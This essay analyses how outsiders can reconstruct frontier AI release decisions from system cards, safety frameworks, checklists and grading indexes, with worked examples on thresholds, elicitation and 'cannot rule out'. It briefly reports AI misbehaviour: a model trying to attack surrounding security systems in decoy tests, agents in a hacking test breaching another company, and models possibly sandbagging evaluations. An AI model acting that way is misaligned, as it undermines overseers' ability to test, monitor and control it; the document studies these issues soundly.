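# Reconstructing AI release decisions from published safety test results

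## What lies between a test result and a decision to release a model?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that build the most capable AI models test new models for abilities that could do great harm. The main abilities they test for are helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, and speeding up AI research. The companies publish the results and announce that the model can be released, often with extra protections. An outsider who wants to know why the results justified the release relies mostly on system cards and safety frameworks.

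A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, giving its safety tests and conclusions. Some developers call it a model card or a safety report. Google DeepMind puts full results in safety reports and a summary in model cards. The contents page of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists safeguards, special access for trusted users, testing methods, a chapter for each type of danger, and tests by outsiders. Developers can revise these documents after release. For example, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on always-on agents built on GPT-6 Astra to the model's card nearly four weeks after launch.

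A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and 11 other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California and the EU now also impose legal duties. OpenAI (2026) addresses those duties in a separate document.

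Developers revise the rules often. Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by July 2026 and Google's version 3.1 by April. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a replacement was on the way. (In that breach, AI agents running a hacking test broke into another company's systems.)

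### What a threshold looks like

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. The three main frameworks all have one for weapons that could kill large numbers of people, which makes them easy to compare.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the danger from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat.

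Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels and, since April 2026, lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. A model reaches the critical level for weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to warn that a model may reach them before the next full assessment.

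Anthropic used to organise its rules around numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under the version Anthropic (2024) adopted, crossing a threshold meant moving from ASL-2 protections to the stricter ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies less on levels and more on written arguments for safety, but it keeps the ASL-3 protections for models that can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

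None of these definitions includes a test score, and they use different baselines. OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, while Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Two companies could therefore get the same result on the same test and reasonably disagree about whether it matters.

### The six steps

Older industries already have a routine for getting from evidence to a decision about risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes its core as analysing a risk, judging it against criteria set beforehand, and reducing it until it is acceptable. Google follows roughly this order, starting with the model's risk without protections, then considering safeguards, and finally deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. Dividing the process further, into six steps, helps when reading a system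 card. The example here is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. The evidence comes mostly from *Path to Astra* (2026), an account OpenAI published two days earlier.

1. A test score. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws, and it scored 100%. To check a score, a reader needs to know what the tasks were, how many there were, which version of the model the developer tested, and what tools and how many attempts it allowed. On a follow-up test, OpenAI's results for Astra came from a special access tier for defensive security work, and the ordinary product might score lower.

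2. A conclusion about what the model can do. Attacking known flaws is a different skill from finding new ones. OpenAI's experts therefore also assessed Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both, and in the browser it chained them together until it could run commands on the host computer. Here the reader needs the argument that links the test tasks to the real danger, and some account of what might have pushed the results up or down.

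3. A threshold call, meaning the developer's conclusion that a model is below a threshold, has crossed it, or cannot be shown to be below it. One way to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to produce working attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company could not yet rule this out; by 1 September it had concluded that Astra qualified. The reader needs the exact wording of the threshold and the reason the evidence meets it. OpenAI gave the wording. But its expert-led examples came from one browser and one operating system, and it did not explain how it got from there to "many".

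4. The safeguards this requires. OpenAI demands strong safeguards before release for a model at High, and during development as well for a model at Critical. A reader needs the version of the framework in force on the day, and a list of what the developer actually put in place. For Astra, OpenAI described training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated filters, monitoring that can stop a task midway, and limits on access. Version 2 of the framework has no list for Critical to compare these with. OpenAI's rule there is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

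5. A judgement of residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. So about one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, down from about two in five. OpenAI did not report how many of those the filters and monitors would then catch, or how many would be too many. It concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". To check that, a reader needs results from attacks on all the layers together, and a statement of how much risk the company is prepared to accept.

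6. The release decision: whether to make the model available, to whom, and under which safeguards. The reader needs to know who decided, on what conditions, and what they weighed against the risk. OpenAI has promised to publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision" for major releases. Anthropic has promised to explain, in Risk Reports that come out every three to six months, whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Those reports do not accompany each launch, so a reader of an Anthropic system card may have to look for part of the reasoning elsewhere.

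Both OpenAI and Google admit that release decisions involve judgement as well as measurement. OpenAI bases its threshold calls partly on "holistic judgment", and Google warns that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Some judgement seems unavoidable in any risk assessment, and its use is not an objection in itself. For an outsider, it matters whether the developer explains the judgement or only announces its result.

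### Why a score can mislead

Elicitation is the use of tools, prompts and repeated attempts to bring out a model's full ability during testing. If a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of its attempts, a tester who allows one attempt per task will record a score of about 20%. But an attacker who can try ten times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

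Developers' tests can underestimate what a model can do. In an October 2024 review of the first year of its policy, included in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, which means taking several answers and keeping the best one. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. OpenAI tries to match a capable attacker by testing at the highest settings, with the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to use a model after release.

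Google makes an exception for AI research, where it also looks at how much its models have sped up its own work, because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than its own staff to use the models to speed up such research.

Weak elicitation matters most when the score is low. A high score shows that the model can do the task, however little the testers tried, but a low score might mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not find it.

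The opposite problem is saturation, when models score so high on a test that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. If a harmless model gets 48 of 50 questions right and a dangerous one gets 49, the difference could easily be luck, so a reader cannot tell from the scores which model is dangerous. Saturation affects rule-out tests most. Any model with the dangerous ability should pass a rule-out test, so the test offers reassurance only as long as models fail it.

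Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so a better model could not score higher. OpenAI built a new test, though the reason it gave was concern that a model's training data might already contain the answers (contamination). The new test has 20 recent, severe flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each flaw is worth five percentage points, so the test can distinguish Astra from a much weaker model but is not much use for distinguishing it from a close rival.

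### The model and the product

Testers remove a model's refusals to find out the worst that someone could get from it, but ordinary customers never use that version. A judgment about whether a model has reached a capability threshold therefore describes what it can do before safeguards, while residual risk is the risk that remains in the product people can use. The finding that Astra had reached Critical established how much protection the product needed, but not whether it had that protection.

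OpenAI gave models a very hard hacking task and set up decoys to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests without its cyber safeguards and warned that the figures do not describe normal use.

Google accepts the risk of a model that reaches none of its capability levels, reasoning that such a model should not be able to contribute much to severe harm. If a model does reach a level, Google accepts the risk only after judging that safeguards have reduced it enough. The most important evidence to check is the capability tests and the elicitation behind them in the first case, and the safeguard tests in the second.

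Developers can also judge whether a risk is acceptable by comparing their model with others. When Google assesses the risk of misuse, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. If a rival's equally capable model has few safeguards, releasing another adds less danger. OpenAI may relax its requirements in such a case, provided it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic has committed to saying when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks from other companies' models. A reader therefore needs to know whether "acceptable risk" means risk that is low in absolute terms or low compared with other developers' models.

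### Release to whom?

A company usually makes more than one release decision for a model. OpenAI released Astra to the general public, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that it would reserve the most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers. The public and the testers got the same underlying model with different safeguards, and the residual risk is different for each group.

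A developer's staff may use a model for weeks before anyone outside sees it, often with fewer restrictions, but this internal use gets less attention than external release. Theft of the model and harmful actions it takes on its own are greater dangers at this stage than misuse by outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) accordingly has separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company required Astra to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it.

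The rules also differ between external and internal deployment. For thresholds about misuse, Google requires its deployment safeguards only when it releases a model externally, but for thresholds about AI research, it also requires them for high-risk uses inside the company. A claim that a model "met the requirements for deployment" is therefore hard to check without knowing which deployment the developer meant.

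### Why outsiders want the reasoning

The developer sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides what the results mean and earns money if the model is released. Outside experts may contribute evidence, but the company makes the final decision. This doesn't show that any given decision was wrong, but a reader who has only the scores and the announcement must take the steps between them on trust. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge whether the arguments are adequate.

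A stated reason also helps outsiders check later decisions. Suppose OpenAI said that Astra reached Critical because it broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system unaided. Anyone could then check whether the next model does the same, and ask for an explanation if OpenAI gave it a lower label. If the reason was an overall impression of the evidence, outsiders would have no specific criterion for checking the next decision.

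## How do outsiders try to reconstruct a release decision?

Some researchers score system cards against a checklist, and others read them closely as arguments. Two researchers have proposed requiring developers to list the assumptions behind their tests, and one watchdog grades whole companies.

### Scoring system cards against a checklist

STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological dangers. McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, the model's results, a comparison such as human experts' scores, and how the testers interpreted the results.

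That October, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM checklist to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose cards that were among the most detailed of their time. The companies published all three before STREAM existed, so they could not have written the cards to follow it.

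For most tests, two analysts scored the card separately and noted the passages behind each judgement. For lack of time, only one analyst did this for Gemini. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. They counted a criterion as partly met if the card gave a set minimum of detail, and as fully met if it also gave most or all of the rest. Before finalising the scores, they invited each company's safety team to object.

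| System card | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test. The companies also had different gaps in their reporting. A card combining the best reporting from all three would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so each company could have improved a good deal by copying the others.

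For example, all three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Google reported confidence intervals, which show how far a score might move by chance, but no scores for human experts. OpenAI and Anthropic reported the experts' scores but no confidence intervals.

Leaving out the confidence interval weakens the first step, the score. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and experts average 36. The model's 95% confidence interval is about 30 to 50, so its lead could easily be luck.

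Without expert scores, readers can't take the second step, from the model's score to a conclusion about what it can do. Google's readers could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat earlier Gemini models, but not whether it was close to expert level. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model, though, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test, in which they had to find every correct answer instead of picking one.

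The choice of version affected OpenAI's results too. On the easier version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on the harder version, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The earlier tie may have been due to saturation. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used but had not warned readers how that might affect the comparison, though SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card came out.

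### What no card contained

None of the three cards met seven of the criteria, even partly. Reed and colleagues single out three of these omissions:

- Example questions. Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without seeing one, a reader cannot tell whether the questions call for remembered facts or for planning, so the link between the test and the real danger is missing.
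- A full account of elicitation, which readers need most when a score is low.
- Falsification conditions, meaning the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion.

The missing falsification conditions matter most for reconstructing a decision, because without them outsiders can't check the third step, the threshold call. Suppose a model beats experts on four tests out of ten and the company concludes that it is below the threshold. Unless the company says whether six wins, or all ten, would have changed its conclusion, outsiders can't tell whether it relied on the test results or would have concluded the same thing regardless.

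OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but neither explained publicly how different results would have combined into a higher risk level. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than expected, while remaining free to change their minds.

STREAM's criteria stop at the threshold call. None of them cover whether the safeguards are good enough, how much risk remains, or who approved the release. They also leave out human trials and red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model, although developers rely on both. The comparison's three authors had all helped write the checklist, and they accept that reasonable people could score the cards differently. Their sample is now old, and they had the impression that reporting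 had been getting more detailed.

Automation allows a much larger sample but a shallower check of each result. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) checked about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks, not only safety tests. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result, so it couldn't be compared with anyone else's. Where several had reported, their results differed by more than the study's 5% cut-off about half the time. These findings are useful evidence about scores, but they can't show whether a score justified a release.

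### Reading the card as an argument

A close reader can trace a release decision beyond the judgment about whether a model crossed a threshold, to the safeguards and the residual risk. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, the oldest being the 2023 GPT-4 system card. For each document, Samadi asked whether an outsider could trace the path from the tested version of the model, through the test and the threshold, to the safeguards, the residual risk and the approval.

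Samadi ranked two documents highest. One was Anthropic's card for Claude 4, because Anthropic tied its uncertainty about a threshold to a specific action, the use of stronger safeguards. The other was Meta's report on its Muse Spark model. Meta estimated chemical and biological risk before safeguards, described the safeguards, and then estimated the remaining risk. This lets readers distinguish what the model can do from the risk of the product, though the case then depends on evidence that the safeguards work.

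The other documents had more limited strengths. OpenAI warned in its o1 card that its tests gave only a lower bound on the risk and that the version it tested was not quite the final one. Its scorecard for GPT-4o showed an overall rating of medium, which came from the model's persuasion score. Samadi worries that readers will remember a label like this and forget how the company arrived at it. Google concluded in its short model card for Gemini 3 Pro that the model had reached no critical capability level, but it put most of the reasoning in a separate report.

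Samadi found the same gaps at all four companies. They rarely published their exact prompts and testing tools, how they had calibrated their thresholds, or figures from monitoring after release. Records of the decision also tend to stay inside the company. A companion article, *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026), traces the process set out in OpenAI's framework: one internal report on capabilities, another on safeguards, advice from a safety group, and a decision by the company's leaders. The public gets a compressed version, but outsiders can at least learn from the framework which documents to ask for.

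Samadi does not treat these gaps as evidence of bad faith, since companies have commercial and security reasons to withhold information. The ranking also does not measure safety, because a company could clearly explain a poor decision.

This is also one person's judgement, published on the author's own website. Samadi gave no numerical scores and used no second reader, so if someone else ranked the documents differently, there would be no procedure for settling it. The age of the documents complicates the ranking too. GPT-4 came out before any of these companies had published a safety framework, so it is hardly surprising that its card explains less about thresholds than Meta's report from 2026. (Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Safety Claims is another close reading, of companies' claims about dangerous capabilities.)

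Samadi rated the Claude 4 card favorably, but Reed and colleagues found that Anthropic had met fewer than half of the STREAM criteria on even its best-reported test. These findings are compatible because Anthropic explained fairly well how its threshold decision led to its safeguards, but much less well how its test results led to that decision.

### Asking developers to declare their assumptions

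Checklists and close readings both depend on what a developer has chosen to write. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argued that any regulation based on AI tests should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and give reasons for each one. Outside experts would then review the reasons.

They list three assumptions behind the claim that an existing model lacks a dangerous ability:

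- The developer has considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
- The test tasks are a good stand-in for the dangerous task.
- The testers brought out the model's full ability.

Rule-out tests depend on the assumption that a model needs the tested skill to help someone make a weapon. Suppose a developer finds that a model can't fix errors in laboratory procedures. That result shows very little if the weapon can be made without that skill, or if a person could fix the errors while the model helped with the other steps.

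Barnett and Thiergart give seven more assumptions for predictions about future models. Developers often plan to watch for lesser abilities that should appear before dangerous ones and serve as warning signs. This works only if the lesser abilities do appear first, and early enough for testers to detect them. Barnett and Thiergart knew of no way to predict how large the gap between the two would be, or whether there would be one.

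They thought developers might be able to justify the three assumptions for existing models when the danger is people misusing them, because experts can study what attackers would do and testers can work with versions of the model that attackers never get. They were much more pessimistic about models acting on their own, which might find routes to harm that no human had considered, or deliberately do badly on a test.

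They suggest that development should not continue if a developer's justifications are inadequate, and they believe that many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified. Together, these views could stop a great deal of AI development, which makes the full proposal hard to accept for anyone less worried about the risks. But a list of assumptions would be useful even without a halt to development. If outsiders knew that a decision about whether a model had crossed a threshold depended on a particular test being a good proxy, they would know what to dispute. People who review complete safety cases already work this way. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), for example, the reviewers wrote counter-arguments to the company's main claims.

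### Grading the companies

Many ratings assess a company's rules rather than its decisions. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Nvidia 43% for transparency about test results, based on what the company promised in its framework to share. A score like that is weak evidence of whether a particular model was ready for release.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to grading whether companies explain their decisions. For the July edition, the institute's staff went through the published documents for one leading model from each of nine companies. For each type of danger, they recorded the company's decision under its safety framework and the reasons for it, where they could find them.

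For chemical and biological risk, the staff found both for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. xAI had published test results for Grok 4.1 but had not assigned it a risk level. The staff found no decision for the models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral. This is probably the most useful part of the index for reconstructing release decisions, because it quickly shows which companies gave a reason.

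A panel of seven outside experts then awarded the grades. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D− and the other four an F. The panel did not grade the rationale separately. It was one part of the risk assessment grade, along with human trials, outside testing and rewards for people who report flaws, and each expert decided how much weight to give each item. So a company could improve its grade without explaining its decisions any better.

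Samadi, who assessed whether a reader could follow the argument, rated Meta's Muse Spark report as one of the two best documents. The panel had evidence from the same report but judged the whole testing programme, and it graded Meta well below its three main rivals.

Recording a rationale is also different from checking it. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 was below its High threshold for speeding up AI research. The Future of Life Institute summarised the reason as only modest improvements over the previous model on OpenAI's internal tests. A small improvement does not by itself show how far either model was from the threshold, and the grading sheet has no place to note this.

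The institute acknowledges that it must assume companies' official reports are true, and that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It also keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so an outsider can't fully reconstruct the index's verdicts. Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. That is a reason to read the grades with some care, but it matters less for the recorded decisions and rationales, which anyone can compare with the original documents.

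### Does this reward disclosure instead of good reasoning?

A company could satisfy every item on a checklist and still draw the wrong conclusion, or make a careful decision and describe it badly. Scoring may also change what companies write. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which presents an automated system for scoring model documentation, warns that developers may aim for a high score instead of real transparency. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises the related worry that companies will treat a proposed standard as the most they need to do.

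The objection is right about high scores, which show only that the information needed for a check is available. Low scores are more informative, because outsiders cannot check reasoning that depends on missing details, even if the reasoning is sound. Disclosure can also expose a problem that the company did not point out. OpenAI stated which version of the virology test it used, so Reed and colleagues could show that the tie between o3 and o1 might be an effect of the test's format.

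Companies can reasonably reply that some details are dangerous to publish. A realistic test question about weapons could help someone build one, and a full account of elicitation could help an attacker get more out of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this the transparency-security trade-off. Barnett and Thiergart allow for it by asking developers to publish their assumptions only where doing so would be safe.

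STREAM also lets companies withhold sensitive details. A company still gets credit if it says that it left something out because it was sensitive and a third party who has seen the details vouches for them. A company can also publish a question with the name of the pathogen removed, as OpenAI did in 2024. But finding a third party is difficult. The Future of Life Institute looked at nine companies and found no mention of any of them commissioning independent experts to verify their internal safety tests. Several had let outsiders run new tests, but an outside tester can report what the model did in those tests without checking how the company ran the original ones.

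The danger of publishing details is also a poor reason to leave out falsification conditions. A company could say that it would have put a model in a higher category if the model had matched experts on eight tests out of ten, without helping anyone make a weapon. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies leave these conditions out because the science of testing is young and because they prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole, which makes the judgement hard to write down in advance.

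## What does "cannot rule out" mean as a decision rule?

When a company writes that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, it has neither found the capability nor shown that it is missing. Under some safety frameworks, failing to show that it is missing is enough to require stronger safeguards, so the phrase can determine the company's next step as well as describe its evidence.

A developer can make three threshold calls:

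- Ruled out. The evidence is good enough to conclude that the model is below the threshold, and ordinary protections will do.
- Crossed. The evidence is good enough to conclude that the model has reached the threshold, and the stronger safeguards apply.
- Neither. The evidence supports neither conclusion, so the model's status is undecided. "Cannot rule out" belongs here.

Safety frameworks rely heavily on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", but a simple if-then commitment doesn't cover a model whose capability level nobody knows. Several developers had such a model in 2025 and added safeguards as a precaution, including Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent. The same problem came up later with GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 4 Argon.

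### Who has to prove what

A developer that adds safeguards because it cannot rule out a dangerous capability has put the burden of proof on the claim of safety. When test results are inconclusive, it keeps stronger protections on the model until someone shows that the model is safe. Another developer could take the same evidence and keep ordinary protections until someone shows that the model is dangerous.

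Anthropic wrote this rule into its policy in October 2024. Until then it had relied on tests specified in advance. It came to think that such tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. So it began to require an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below the threshold. If it could not make that case, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It first used the rule seven months later.

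Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the affirmative case to support much the same assumptions about routes to harm, tests and elicitation that Barnett and Thiergart wanted developers to declare. The case also had to include an informal forecast of how far additional training and better elicitation might raise the results before the next full round of testing. A gap in any part of the case can leave a model's status undecided, so a model that had done nothing alarming could get stronger safeguards because the testers doubted their own elicitation. Anthropic expected this to happen. In a footnote, it described a possibly "substantial period" in which models are "not demonstrably close" to the threshold but the company can't rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

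To rule out a threshold, Anthropic had to show that the model was "unlikely" to reach it, barring surprising advances in widely available ways of improving a finished model. That standard is well short of proof, and it probably has to be. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do. If "ruled out" meant certainty, no capable model would qualify. The standard's strictness therefore depends on the meaning of "unlikely", and Anthropic put no number on it. The chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy decided whether a case was good enough.

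It is also unclear whether Anthropic saw the extra safeguards as required or optional. When it announced them for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it must apply the higher standard if it has "not yet determined" that a model is far enough below the threshold. It also wrote that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" and release a model under a higher standard than it is sure the model needs. The safeguards were the same on either reading. But if they were optional, Anthropic could have skipped them without breaking its policy, and outsiders would have had no violation to catch.

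*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a much broader burden of proof than Anthropic's rule does. Developers would have to prove safety through full safety cases, instead of leaving others to find the failures afterwards. Anthropic's rule concerns only whether a model has reached a threshold, and a company that can't show its model is below the threshold has to add safeguards but can still release it.

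### The arithmetic behind the rule

Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold, *L* the harm to expect if a model over the threshold goes out unprotected, and *c* the cost of the safeguards. Assume for the moment that the safeguards prevent all of that harm. Releasing the model without them has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Releasing it with them costs *c*. The safeguards are therefore worth applying when

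*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*.

If the harm would be 100 times as large as the cost of the safeguards, the cut-off is a 1% chance of harm. A developer that is 95% sure its model is harmless should still add the safeguards, because the remaining 5% is above the cut-off. If the safeguards would prevent only half the harm, the cut-off doubles to 2%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning in statistical form to the choice between releasing a model and delaying it. A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should allow release only if the odds that the model is dangerous are 1 to 100 or lower. Kaur proposes that developers publish this ratio, along with the odds of danger they assumed before testing.

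Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish *p* or the cut-off for their threshold decisions. Someone who reads that a company "cannot rule out" a capability learns that *p* was above the cut-off, but it might have been 2% or 60%.

In medicine, an unstated cut-off can vary widely. Doctors often have to decide whether to treat tuberculosis before a test has confirmed it, and they can use the same kind of formula to find the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research and reports that calculations put this cut-off at around 2–3%, while doctors asked for their own mostly gave answers between 20% and 50%. One possible reason is that doctors feel worse about a death caused by unnecessary treatment than about a death from untreated disease. The cut-off also depends on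 the patient. In one study of people with HIV, it was 3.4% for an unstable hospital patient with suspected tuberculosis outside the brain and about 80% for a stable one.

AI developers may have a similar gap between the cut-off they would calculate and the one they use, and they also have a financial reason for it. A company pays much of the cost of safeguards, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a weapon. If the cut-off would be 1% when all the harm is counted, a company that counts only a tenth of the harm will use 10%. The possibility of such reasoning is a good argument for publishing the cut-off, though this example doesn't show that any company reasons this way.

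### An invented example

In this made-up example, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is over the danger threshold, and it gives the model a rule-out test. A model passes if it completes the dangerous tasks. Dangerous models pass 95% of the time and harmless ones 30% of the time. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such models, 200 of them dangerous, and then the results if harmless models also passed 95% of the time.

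| Test | Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful test | Fail | 10 | 560 | about 2% |
| Useful test | Pass | 190 | 240 | about 44% |
| Saturated test | Fail | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Saturated test | Pass | 190 | 760 | 20% |

With the useful test, a fail lowers *p* from 20% to about 2%, and a pass raises it to about 44%. If the cut-off is 5%, the developer can rule the capability out after a fail and should add safeguards after a pass. Even after a pass, the model is more likely harmless than dangerous, so "cannot rule out" is the correct description of the evidence and "crossed" would be wrong.

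The result would not change the decision of a developer with a cut-off of 1%, because *p* stays above 1% even after a fail, or of one with a cut-off of 50%, because *p* stays below 50% even after a pass. De Rooij and colleagues describe the same principle in medicine, where a test is worth doing only if its result could change the treatment.

With the saturated test, *p* stays at 20% whatever the result because, as Kaur explains, a result is not evidence if safe and unsafe models produce it equally often. A developer that starts above its cut-off cannot rule anything out by repeating a saturated test, so it needs a harder test or a different kind of evidence.

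The same figures show how weak elicitation makes a fail less informative. Suppose the testers elicit abilities so poorly that a dangerous model passes only half the time, while harmless models still pass 30% of the time. A fail then lowers *p* only to about 15%, which is above the 5% cut-off, so the developer should no longer claim to have ruled the capability out. Developers can estimate how often a dangerous model would pass by testing a model they know has the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

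The number of attempts also matters. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats ruling out a capability as a standard statistical test. The developer picks the highest success rate it could tolerate and checks whether the results show that the model's true rate is lower. If a model fails a dangerous task 30 times out of 30, its true success rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 failures in a row, and more if many of the questions are variations on one another. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

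### Why models end up undecided

Developers could once rule out capabilities more easily because models failed the tests. In early 2025, the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that arguing a model was unable to do harm would stop working within a year. Developers would then have to argue that their safeguards could stop a capable model from doing harm.

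By February 2026 Anthropic was describing a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

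A shortage of time has the same effect. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some outside testers say they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Rushed testing makes safety harder to show, even though it doesn't make the model more dangerous. Under Anthropic's rule, the developer must then make up for the missing evidence by adding safeguards. That should encourage thorough testing when safeguards are expensive, but a developer that has already built them has much less to gain from finding out whether the model needs them.

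### Caution, or a way to avoid deciding?

The rule is cautious because a developer that adds unnecessary safeguards loses *c*, while one that leaves out necessary safeguards risks *L*, which may be thousands of deaths. The main safeguard in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is a set of filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic expected them to block a small amount of legitimate work and to need moderately more computing power. These losses matter, especially to biologists, but they are small compared with the harm from a biological attack.

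A developer can remain undecided for as long as it likes. In 2025 Anthropic aimed to finish testing and make its decision within about a month, but it set no deadline for settling a question it had left open, so it could carry the same uncertainty from one model to the next. Anthropic has acknowledged one harmful consequence. It had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. But it is hard to ask a whole industry to accept new burdens because of something that may not be true, and Anthropic found that its uncertainty "translates into a weak external case".

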